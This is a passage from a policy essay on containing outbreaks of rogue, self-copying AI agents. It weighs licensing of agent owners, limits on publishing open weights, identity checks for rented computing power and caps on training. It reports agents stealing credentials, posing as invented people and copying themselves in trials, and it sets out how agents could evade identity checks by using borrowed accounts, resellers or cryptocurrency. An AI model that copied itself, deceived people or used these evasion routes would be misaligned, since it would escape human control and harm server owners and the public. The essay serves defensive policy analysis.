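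Identifiers could also separate declared agents from undeclared ones, if websites can recognise the undeclared ones. This may be difficult, because an agent that omits its identifier may look like a person. The blog post suggests watching for unusual patterns and inhuman speed, and using puzzles meant to tell people from machines. But a capable agent could slow down, and one of the agents in AISI's tests posed as several invented people. Websites could instead require everyone to prove they are human, but this would extend the burden from people who run agents to everyone who uses the internet.

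A licence can't control a rogue agent that has no owner, because there is nobody to fine or test for competence. The agent has no reason to show a code that would identify it, and it could steal someone else's, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face stole cloud and cluster credentials from inside the company's systems. In the hypothetical outbreak, some of the 10,000 copies might still carry the code of whoever launched the first agent, and revoking that code would hinder them. The others could keep renting servers from any company that doesn't ask for a code.

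### The case for licensing

Even so, one person is enough to start an outbreak. A careless hobbyist might give an agent a credit card and an open-ended goal, then forget about it. Another might believe that agents deserve to be free and release one deliberately. If millions of people run agents, even a very small risk from each adds up. A rule that imposes little burden could prevent some outbreaks, even if it didn't prevent most.

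Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a million people run agents at home, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of starting an outbreak, which comes to one outbreak a decade on average. If each outbreak does $143 million of damage, the figure calculated earlier for 46 days of unchecked doubling, the expected damage is about $14 per owner per year. A licence that prevented 30% of outbreaks would save about $4 per owner a year, so it would not be worth having if it cost each owner $50 a year in fees and lost time.

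The result would reverse if outbreaks were about 12 times as likely or as harmful, and more capable models could plausibly make them so. A free licence that took five minutes to get would be easier to justify even now. The argument for licensing is therefore reasonable, but it supports a light requirement more than a demanding one.

The 30% is also an assumption, and it might be too generous. Someone who wants to release an agent for ideological reasons will not apply for a licence. A competence test is more likely to work on careless owners, though safer default settings might achieve much of the same benefit. If agent software by default required the owner's approval to rent a server and limited spending, every new user would start with those protections, including those who didn't know about licensing.

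### The case against licensing

A serious licensing scheme would be very hard to enforce. The United States already had tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations in March 2026, and OpenClaw is only one framework. An inspector outside a house cannot tell whether a computer inside is running an agent. An agent that calls a commercial model may produce much the same traffic as a person using a chatbot, and an agent that uses a local model doesn't need to contact a model provider. Thorough enforcement would require widespread searches or close inspection of private internet traffic. More likely, authorities would prosecute a few owners after something went wrong, which might deter carelessness but would not stop the agents involved.

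Licensing could also discourage independent research. Outsiders found the exposed OpenClaw control panels, and Saxton learned something useful from a small model and a few household lights. Requiring Saxton to pass an exam first would have done little for anyone's safety. A researcher who wanted to watch 200 agents interact on a closed network would need 200 registrations or an exemption. If Estonia's initial limit of one agent per person became a condition of running agents, that experiment would be illegal.

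Judging by the 2026 incidents, a licence for hobbyists would also burden the wrong people. Most of the known cases involved agents run by developers or professional testers, whom a licence for home users would not have affected. Hobbyists are harder to organise than large companies, and few could afford a lobbyist. They have some allies. OpenClaw and several makers of software for running models at home signed the 2026 open letter defending open weights, but that letter is about publishing models and doesn't discuss licences for the people who use them.

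As with approval rules, a better licence would cover only agents that can open accounts or rent servers without asking, so it would not apply to Saxton's lights. Even a perfect licence would address only outbreaks that start with licensed owners. It would make those outbreaks less likely with both present and future models, but it would not change how capable the downloaded models are.

### Why publication cannot be undone

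Controls on publication act earlier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save a copy, modify it and pass it on under another name. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that compares this with Chinese telecommunications equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE hardware from American networks and replace it. That was slow and expensive even though each piece of equipment could be found, and the copies and modified versions of a downloaded model are far harder to trace.

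Publication also weakens the safeguards that a developer builds into a model. When somebody gets round a hosted model's safeguards, its developer can fix the weakness for every user, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. The developer of a downloadable model has very little control over how people use it. The committee chairs put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading open model at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

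In the hypothetical outbreak, the 2,000 copies that are hardest to shut down would rely on published weights to keep running, and their abilities would depend on the best weights they could download and afford to run. A limit on publication would not affect copies that already have weights, but it could keep later rogue agents from getting a more capable model. It therefore treats the cause more directly than a licence for hobbyists does.

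### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's estimate of four to eight months is a useful guide to the overall gap, but the gap may be smaller in particular fields. The committee chairs argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called the Zhipu model the most capable open model for cyber work so far.

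Other estimates suggest a longer gap. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders believe a shortage of computing power leaves their country roughly two years behind the United States. The founders could be right even though Zhipu matched a particular cyber ability within months, especially if Chinese developers have used the outputs of American models to copy their capabilities, as the committee chairs allege.

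For an outbreak, what a model can do is a more useful measure than how far it trails the leading models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by both. A model that can break into servers and copy itself is dangerous even if a closed model is two years ahead of it. A rule that let developers publish anything more than a year old would eventually let them publish dangerous models.

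People are already using open models in attacks. Several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of one another in late September and early October 2026. The committee chairs cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This was misuse by a person, not an outbreak, but a rogue agent could download the same kinds of tool and model.

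### What the committee chairs recommend

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists five of the joint report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials". They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

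These recommendations address dependence on China more than the dangers of open weights in general. None of the five would stop a developer from publishing a model, and an American initiative would presumably increase the number of open models. Congress is also considering a bill that promotes American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A rogue agent can copy an American model as easily as a Chinese one, though the bill may still be good industrial policy.

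The bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, could still help. If researchers discovered that a model tended to copy itself, a hospital with such a list could quickly find that model in its products and replace it. But the list would not show what a rogue agent was running on a server it had rented.

### The open letter and the Hugging Face case

On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined later, but not Anthropic.

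The letter argues on economic grounds that open models are cheap, encourage competition and let customers keep control of their own data. Its security argument, which matters more here, is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories add that outsiders can inspect open models for weaknesses, whereas relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

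Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to investigate the July intrusion because the safeguards on an American model hindered the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this. The security team first sent records of the attack to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did not have to send the attack data or the credentials in it to an outside provider.

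This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face has an interest in open models because it hosts them, but it said the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing some safeguards for them. Those teams would still have to send sensitive data to the provider, but a developer could avoid this by giving them private copies of its weights without publishing the weights.

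Smaller defenders would still be at a disadvantage. In the comments on the Hugging Face account, one reader asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be good enough for people without expensive hardware. That model copied itself in a third of the runs by Air and colleagues. Features such as low cost and modest hardware requirements make a model useful to both small security teams and rogue agents.

The Center for AI Safety doubts that open models help defenders as much as attackers. It gives the example of a released pathogen, where AI might help develop a vaccine but many people would die before it was ready. In an outbreak of agents, defenders must also find and repair many machines, while an agent needs to find only one that still has a flaw. Open models might therefore improve defence and still make outbreaks worse overall.

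The letter's least convincing request is for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This principle is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, and by the time they cause harm in the real world, the dangerous model will already be on thousands of computers. The signatories support rigorous testing, so they might accept a laboratory demonstration before publication as sufficient evidence, but they don't say what result should stop a release.

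### A rule for publishing weights

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes standards that any model could pass or fail, open or closed, regardless of where it was made. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can already write such standards but cannot make them binding. Contracts could do so, as they did when defence contractors were required to follow the institute's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. Companies would then have a reason to avoid models that failed, but stopping a developer from publishing one would probably still require a law.

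A standard aimed at outbreaks could use tests of self-replication like those in RepliBench. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. They would also have to choose a threshold. Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself onto easy targets, so a strict threshold would come too late for models of that ability. A looser one could still prevent the public release of models that can copy themselves onto well-defended machines.

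A rule restricting the release of downloadable models above a set threshold would be far easier to enforce than a licence for hobbyists. Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, and anyone can see when one is published, so inspectors would not have to search people's homes. The rule would still hinder startups, universities and defenders, especially if the threshold covered models that posed little danger.

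The rule would also have to cover China, where many of the best open models come from. The Chinese government may be more willing to limit publication than American critics assume. Cheung and Wang describe a tiered approach in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Chinese officials may care more about national advantage than rogue agents, but the restriction could have the same effect.

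Even an agreement between the two countries would mainly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. If open models trail by five months and reviews add a year, each dangerous ability becomes downloadable after 17 months instead of five. Defenders could use that year to repair systems and prepare. But if the cost of training a given model halves every year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in five years, and many more organisations will be able to train and publish it.

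## Identity checks for renting computing power

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on, and a rogue agent might rent one from a cloud company. Several proposals would make cloud companies find out who their customers are, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules like the ones banks follow.

### How banks check their customers

A bank must identify each new customer. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really control it or own a large share of it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the rest of the American system. Banks assess each customer's risk, look harder at the riskier ones, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury. They keep records so that investigators can follow the money, and they can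 turn away customers they cannot identify.

These duties achieved little until regulators enforced them. Regulators ignored breaches of the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. Reporting rose sharply afterwards, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring and is now a crime. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

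### Two proposals for cloud companies

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies do much the same for anyone renting very large amounts of computing power. The company would check the customer's registration documents, directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and keep records. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear, and refuse service where the law required it.

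The threshold would be a total number of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out the total from their own bills without looking at a customer's code or data. Alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give them time to finish their checks, and they would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing. Cloud companies can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

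Egan and Heim's scheme was mainly about the Chinese military and dangerous new models, but in a footnote they imagine an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out computing power to copy itself. They want checks to confirm that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But they suggest requiring the checks only for customers who rent about as much as it takes to train a model like GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The agent in the footnote would probably rent far less than that.

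The US Commerce Department was addressing a different problem, foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the department to propose identity checks. Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule that would have covered almost any rented server, however small, including free trials.

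Under the draft, providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses. They would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and for any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. An executive order of October 2023 had added AI to the department's task, so providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks.

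### What became of the draft rule

The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and seems never to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training.

The US government has since concentrated on China. Under a rule in force since 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), American companies can apply to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and the government decides case by case. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will check its own remote users, and must list any of those users in China, Russia or six other places. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, but it is meant to keep out military users and others under American restrictions.

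Congress has been slower. In March, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reported that the House had passed a bill extending export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet, but that the bill was not yet law. In June, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the act would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

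The department then acted without waiting for Congress. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from 16 November that the department had issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced chips and servers. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes the target as China. Providers can hardly obey such a rule without finding out where their customers are, so they will probably do some checking.

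These measures concern advanced chips and foreign rivals, so probably none of them would cover an agent that rented a cheap server in an American's name. An agent that copies only its files does not need advanced chips.

### Why the threshold matters so much

"KYC (know your customer) for compute" can refer to checking a few very large customers or to checking every customer, two policies that differ greatly in scale.

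A modern AI chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53, therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours. With 20,000 chips, it would take nearly five months and cost about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. One chip running for a month performs about 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of that total, and costs $1,440.

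| Customer | Chip-hours | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 70 million | 100% |
| All 2,000 open-weight copies for 30 days, without growth | 1.4 million | 2% |
| One open-weight copy for 30 days | 720 | 0.001% |
| One copy that calls a commercial model | none | practically zero |

The hypothetical outbreak would never trigger a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if all the open-weight copies shared one account and doubled in number every week, they would take more than seven weeks to reach it, by which time there would be over a quarter of a million of them. In practice they would use many accounts, each with a tiny total.

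Lowering the threshold isn't a useful compromise. At 10²¹ operations, an open-weight copy could run for a month before it had to identify itself, and it could avoid the check by opening a new account every week. The 8,000 copies that call commercial models don't rent AI chips, and each uses about as much computing power as a small shop's website. To catch these copies, a rule would have to cover every server rental, however small, and free services too. *Personality Self-Replicators* names free options from Oracle, Render and Hugging Face that would be good enough for an agent.

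The high threshold is much better suited to exposing secret frontier training. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below it or well above it, so few innocent ones would be near it. A developer could try the equivalent of structuring by splitting a run equally among three accounts, which would keep each below the 50% alert. But each account's share would still cost about $46 million, which a sales team would notice. Splitting the run among companies is harder because training works best on closely connected chips.

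To catch those who try anyway, cloud companies would have to compare customers, and antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A larger gap is that a rule for cloud companies wouldn't apply to a developer with its own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that the duties might eventually extend to computing power that companies use in-house.

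### How much a check on every rental would slow an outbreak

Identity checks stop some new copies of a rogue agent from starting, whereas takedowns remove existing ones. If each copy makes one more per week on average, the population doubles weekly. If checks prevent a share *b* of those new copies, the population grows by a factor of 2 − *b* each week.

If checks prevented half the new copies, the 10,000 in the hypothetical outbreak would become about 577,000 after ten weeks, compared with just over 10 million without checks. If they prevented 80%, there would be about 62,000. The population would still be growing in both cases, because the checks don't remove existing copies. But preventing 80% would make takedowns much easier, because police and hosts would have to remove only 17% of the copies each week to hold the number steady, instead of the 50% needed without checks.

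However, *b* is the share of copies that never start, not the share of applications that hosts refuse. If nine hosts refuse an agent and the tenth accepts it, the agent has still copied itself. The value of *b* therefore depends heavily on the least careful hosts, and reaching 80% would require nearly all hosts to take part.

A government with no identity checks already in place could not get this benefit quickly. The Commerce Department expected to give providers about a year to comply. In an emergency, a government could order hosts to check every existing customer within a week, but some legitimate customers would miss the deadline because they were on holiday or mistook the email for a scam. If the hosts had a million legitimate customers and 97% answered in time, the order would cut off the other 30,000, three times the number of rogue copies. Refusing new anonymous accounts would do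 less damage and could start sooner.

### Ways round the check

An agent may not need to open an account. It can use its owner's, as in the example of the agent that copied itself overnight, or steal one. The host's records then show a real person who doesn't know what is happening, but the host can contact that person.

A more basic flaw in the Commerce Department's draft was that it left American customers unverified, so an agent could have given an American name and address. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and similar businesses, pointed out that a provider can't be sure who is foreign until it has checked everyone. The coalition was objecting to the burden of these checks, but its point is also a reason to think the rule would have failed if providers had read it narrowly.

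People can also rent servers on an agent's behalf. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an agent might pay or persuade them, or they might help out of misguided ideology. The essay mentions one person who already wants to create and release self-copying agents. An identity check cannot stop a willing helper, but it puts the helper's name on the account. Someone who would accept $50 to rent a server may hesitate if the police can later find them. This deterrent could well be the most useful effect of a universal check.

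Resellers, who buy server capacity wholesale and rent it out again, might not ask their customers for names. The draft would have applied directly to American resellers and made American providers require foreign resellers to check their customers' identities, though the honesty of foreign resellers would be hard to judge from abroad. It did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, or foreign companies renting out their own servers.

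Banks also had trouble applying identity checks across borders. In 1989, the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them, so that banks elsewhere check customers from those countries more carefully. Egan and Heim want a similar body for computing power. It could work fairly well for frontier training, since American companies own most of the very large data centres, but it would be harder to apply to rogue agents, because an agent needs only one host and small hosts exist almost everywhere.

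Identity checks on rented servers do not cover machines that people already own, so they would be almost irrelevant to an outbreak spreading through TV boxes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready various forms of monitoring are. It finds no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting what happens in data centres, but gives monitoring or restricting consumer hardware its lowest grade, which is reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

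### Cost, privacy and competition

Cost is a serious objection to checking the identity of every customer, but hardly an objection to checking frontier developers. The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied with a survey in which banks' reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500 each. The coalition's members would have had to pay for the checks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because the banks' figures probably reflect complicated corporate clients. But even $39 is nearly eight months' revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month. A $4,500 review would add about 0.003% to the cost of a $140 million training run.

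The two versions differ in the same way on privacy. A customer who spends $140 million on computing is a company negotiating with a sales team, while one who spends $5 might be a journalist protecting a source or a dissident whose government wants a website closed. The coalition said that the department should not in effect require "a license to use the Internet". Thousands of small hosts holding identity documents would also be attractive targets for thieves.

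The privacy objection can be partly answered. Hosts already tend to ask for an email address and a means of payment, so customers who pay by card have given up most of their anonymity. The department dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers and asked whether newer technology could verify people while exposing less of their information. A host might, for example, use a digital identity like Estonia's to confirm that a real person is responsible for an account without keeping a copy of a passport. The loss of privacy would then fall mostly on people who pay in cryptocurrency, some of whom have good reasons for doing so.

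The coalition also feared that customers would leave American hosts for foreign ones and that small companies would suffer most. The draft let each provider design a programme to suit its size and customers, let resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and offered exemptions to providers with good systems for preventing abuse. These concessions would have reduced the burden, but customers and rogue agents could still have moved to foreign hosts that don't check identities.

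These drawbacks are harder to accept without good evidence that universal checks work. In 2023, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications concluded that checking foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors. That conclusion was about human hackers, who can buy stolen identities from other criminals, and early rogue agents might be less resourceful. But RepliBench already includes passing a financial service's identity checks as a task, so it would be unwise to assume agents will stay bad at this.

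Egan and Heim say the two versions could be combined, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. Alternatively, certain behaviour could trigger the check, such as one card paying for accounts under several names or a new server calling a model provider all night. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts learn to spot such servers. Many legitimate apps behave the same way, so a host should ask for identification before shutting anything down. Most customers would not be checked under this approach, but an agent that knew the triggers could try to avoid them.

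### Payments and paid work

Governments could also apply checks where an agent earns and spends money. Banks already verify their customers, so the obvious alternative for an agent is cryptocurrency. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposed identity checks by companies that issue payment stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) lists related proposals to revise banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and set up a whistleblower scheme for violations.

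A stablecoin issuer can most easily check the people who buy coins from it or exchange them for dollars. In between, the coins can pass through any number of digital wallets, so an agent that earned coins and spent them at a host that takes stablecoins might never deal with the issuer. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that agents might switch to new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down. It suggests that financial companies work out how to detect agents and decide in advance when to apply stricter checks.

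Online work platforms could verify workers before paying them. An agent would then need a person's identity to collect its wages, and some people would lend theirs for a share of the money. A platform might notice a translation account that is active day and night, but an agent could spread its jobs over ten borrowed accounts. Strict checks would also shut out honest workers who lack the right documents and may have few other ways to earn money.

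Payment checks would usefully supplement server checks because they can work even when agents rent from foreign hosts that don't ask for names. The agents still have to pay those hosts, and the money may pass through a company that does ask.

### What each version treats

A KYC rule with a high threshold would not slow agents already at large. A government would learn who was training frontier models on rented chips, but knowing this would not by itself make the next model safer. The rule would help treat the cause only if the government used the information, for example to enforce safety duties or a limit on training. It would then be very valuable, because developers could otherwise evade the duties by renting chips through an obscure company. Governments would also have to keep revising the threshold, since better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

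Checking the identity of everyone who rents computing power would mostly treat the symptoms. Unlike a takedown, the checks would still be in force when the next outbreak began, which is an advantage. But even if they worked perfectly and tied every rented server to an accountable person, developers would go on training models in the same way, and a more capable agent would be better at breaking into machines instead of renting them.

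## Limits on training more capable models

A limit on training would restrict how capable frontier models become. Proposals range from a cap on computing power to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and some come from within the AI industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes staff at those four companies asking the US government in July to help plan a slowdown in AI development.

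### The argument for a limit

The argument for limiting frontier training is that outbreaks grow more dangerous as models grow more capable. Frontier training makes models more capable, and nobody can yet ensure that they will behave as their developers intend. If all of this is right, a limit treats the cause, because it should make later outbreaks less likely or less severe.

There is good evidence that more capable models would make an outbreak worse. In the trial by Air and colleagues, the newer Claude model was far better than the older one at installing working copies on other machines. More capable agents would probably also spread faster. If the population in the invented outbreak doubled every five days instead of every seven, it would reach about 485,000 after four weeks, three times the original figure. But defenders use the same models, so a limit on training would also hold back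 their tools. OpenAI refers to a "defenders window", its president Greg Brockman's term for a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders. However, better tools for finding flaws would not protect a TV box whose maker never sends out updates.

The claim that capability comes from frontier training is true only if "training" includes more than building ever larger models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws on frontier AI largely assume capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A limit on training would not cover that method, because it requires more computing power when people use the model. But reinforcement learning is a form of training, and better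 algorithms produce a more capable model only when somebody trains one with them. The claim therefore holds for these methods, but a rule that counts only one ingredient of training will miss many gains in capability.

Few people in the industry dispute that developers cannot yet ensure that their models behave well. In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies have not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", and said he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*).

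The best evidence against a limit is that Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in the replica of its hacking exercise. If each new model behaves better than the last, a limit might delay the solution. But the newer models still took such actions roughly 30% of the time, and researchers can try to improve behaviour without making models more capable. Developers also may not know how well their next model behaves, since Anthropic discovered the problem in Mythos 5 only after releasing it.

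### Models people have already downloaded

A limit on training does not remove models that have already been released. Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.2 both spread in laboratory trials, and anyone can run them, so the next outbreak could easily come from a model that predates the limit. In the invented outbreak, the limit would not affect the 2,000 copies running on open weights.

Supporters can reply that a limit would still restrict how bad later outbreaks become. Defenders could spend years facing the same models and repairing the flaws those models exploit, instead of having to start again every few months against a better attacker.

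Limits on training work only if downloadable models also stop improving. If only the leading companies stopped, downloadable models would catch up in about four to eight months, based on AISI's estimate of the gap, and defenders would no longer have better models than the attackers. The limits therefore have to apply to developers who are behind as well as to the leaders. Even then, people could keep fine-tuning the models they had already downloaded.

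### Compute caps and how they erode

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Engineers estimate this number for pretraining by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's figures can instead multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the hours they ran.

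A fixed cap on computing power weakens as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can do nine times as much effective training under the same cap after two years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to efficiency tripling every year. The present rate is hard to establish because developers keep their figures secret, so the table also shows slower and faster rates.

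| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training under a fixed cap after two years | Cap that would offset the gain after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until gains cancel a tenfold cut in the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |

Compute thresholds are already becoming less effective. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had helped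 to leave the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This adds to the gaps that KQED found in California's law.

Since June, Anthropic has therefore recommended that legal duties begin at 10²⁵ operations. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a lower threshold would bring in more of its own models than of theirs, which makes the advice more credible than most advice companies give about their own regulation. A cap on training at 10²⁵ would be far stricter than these duties, because it would prohibit models that companies already sell.

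The disclosure worried people who had hoped to enforce an international agreement by monitoring large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for such plans, because unmonitored computing power might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that McCandlish had said only "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos, may have needed more. The correction is fair, but if efficiency keeps tripling, unmonitored computing power would be enough for the strongest models only a year or two later.

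Lowering the cap every year would offset the erosion, but inspectors would have to watch more organisations after each reduction. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of a 10²⁶ run, and 2,000 chips could finish it in under five months. Many more companies and universities could afford such a run, and far more buildings could house the chips.

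A government could limit the supply of computing power instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Construction sites are easy to find, so the ban would be simple to enforce. But developers could still train more capable models in existing data centres, and might put more effort into using computing power efficiently.

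### The perplexity proposal

A cap on capability would avoid some of this erosion because it would apply to what training produces. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

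Their preferred measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. It describes how well a model that has been through pretraining alone predicts text it has not seen. At every point in the text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. For *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th correct token, the formula is:

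perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's own source code. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, so progress at prediction is what to track. The paper proposes that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does.

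A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap because a developer who finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the operations still faces the same limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the reply, gives the details.

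The most basic drawback is that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of o3, which scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

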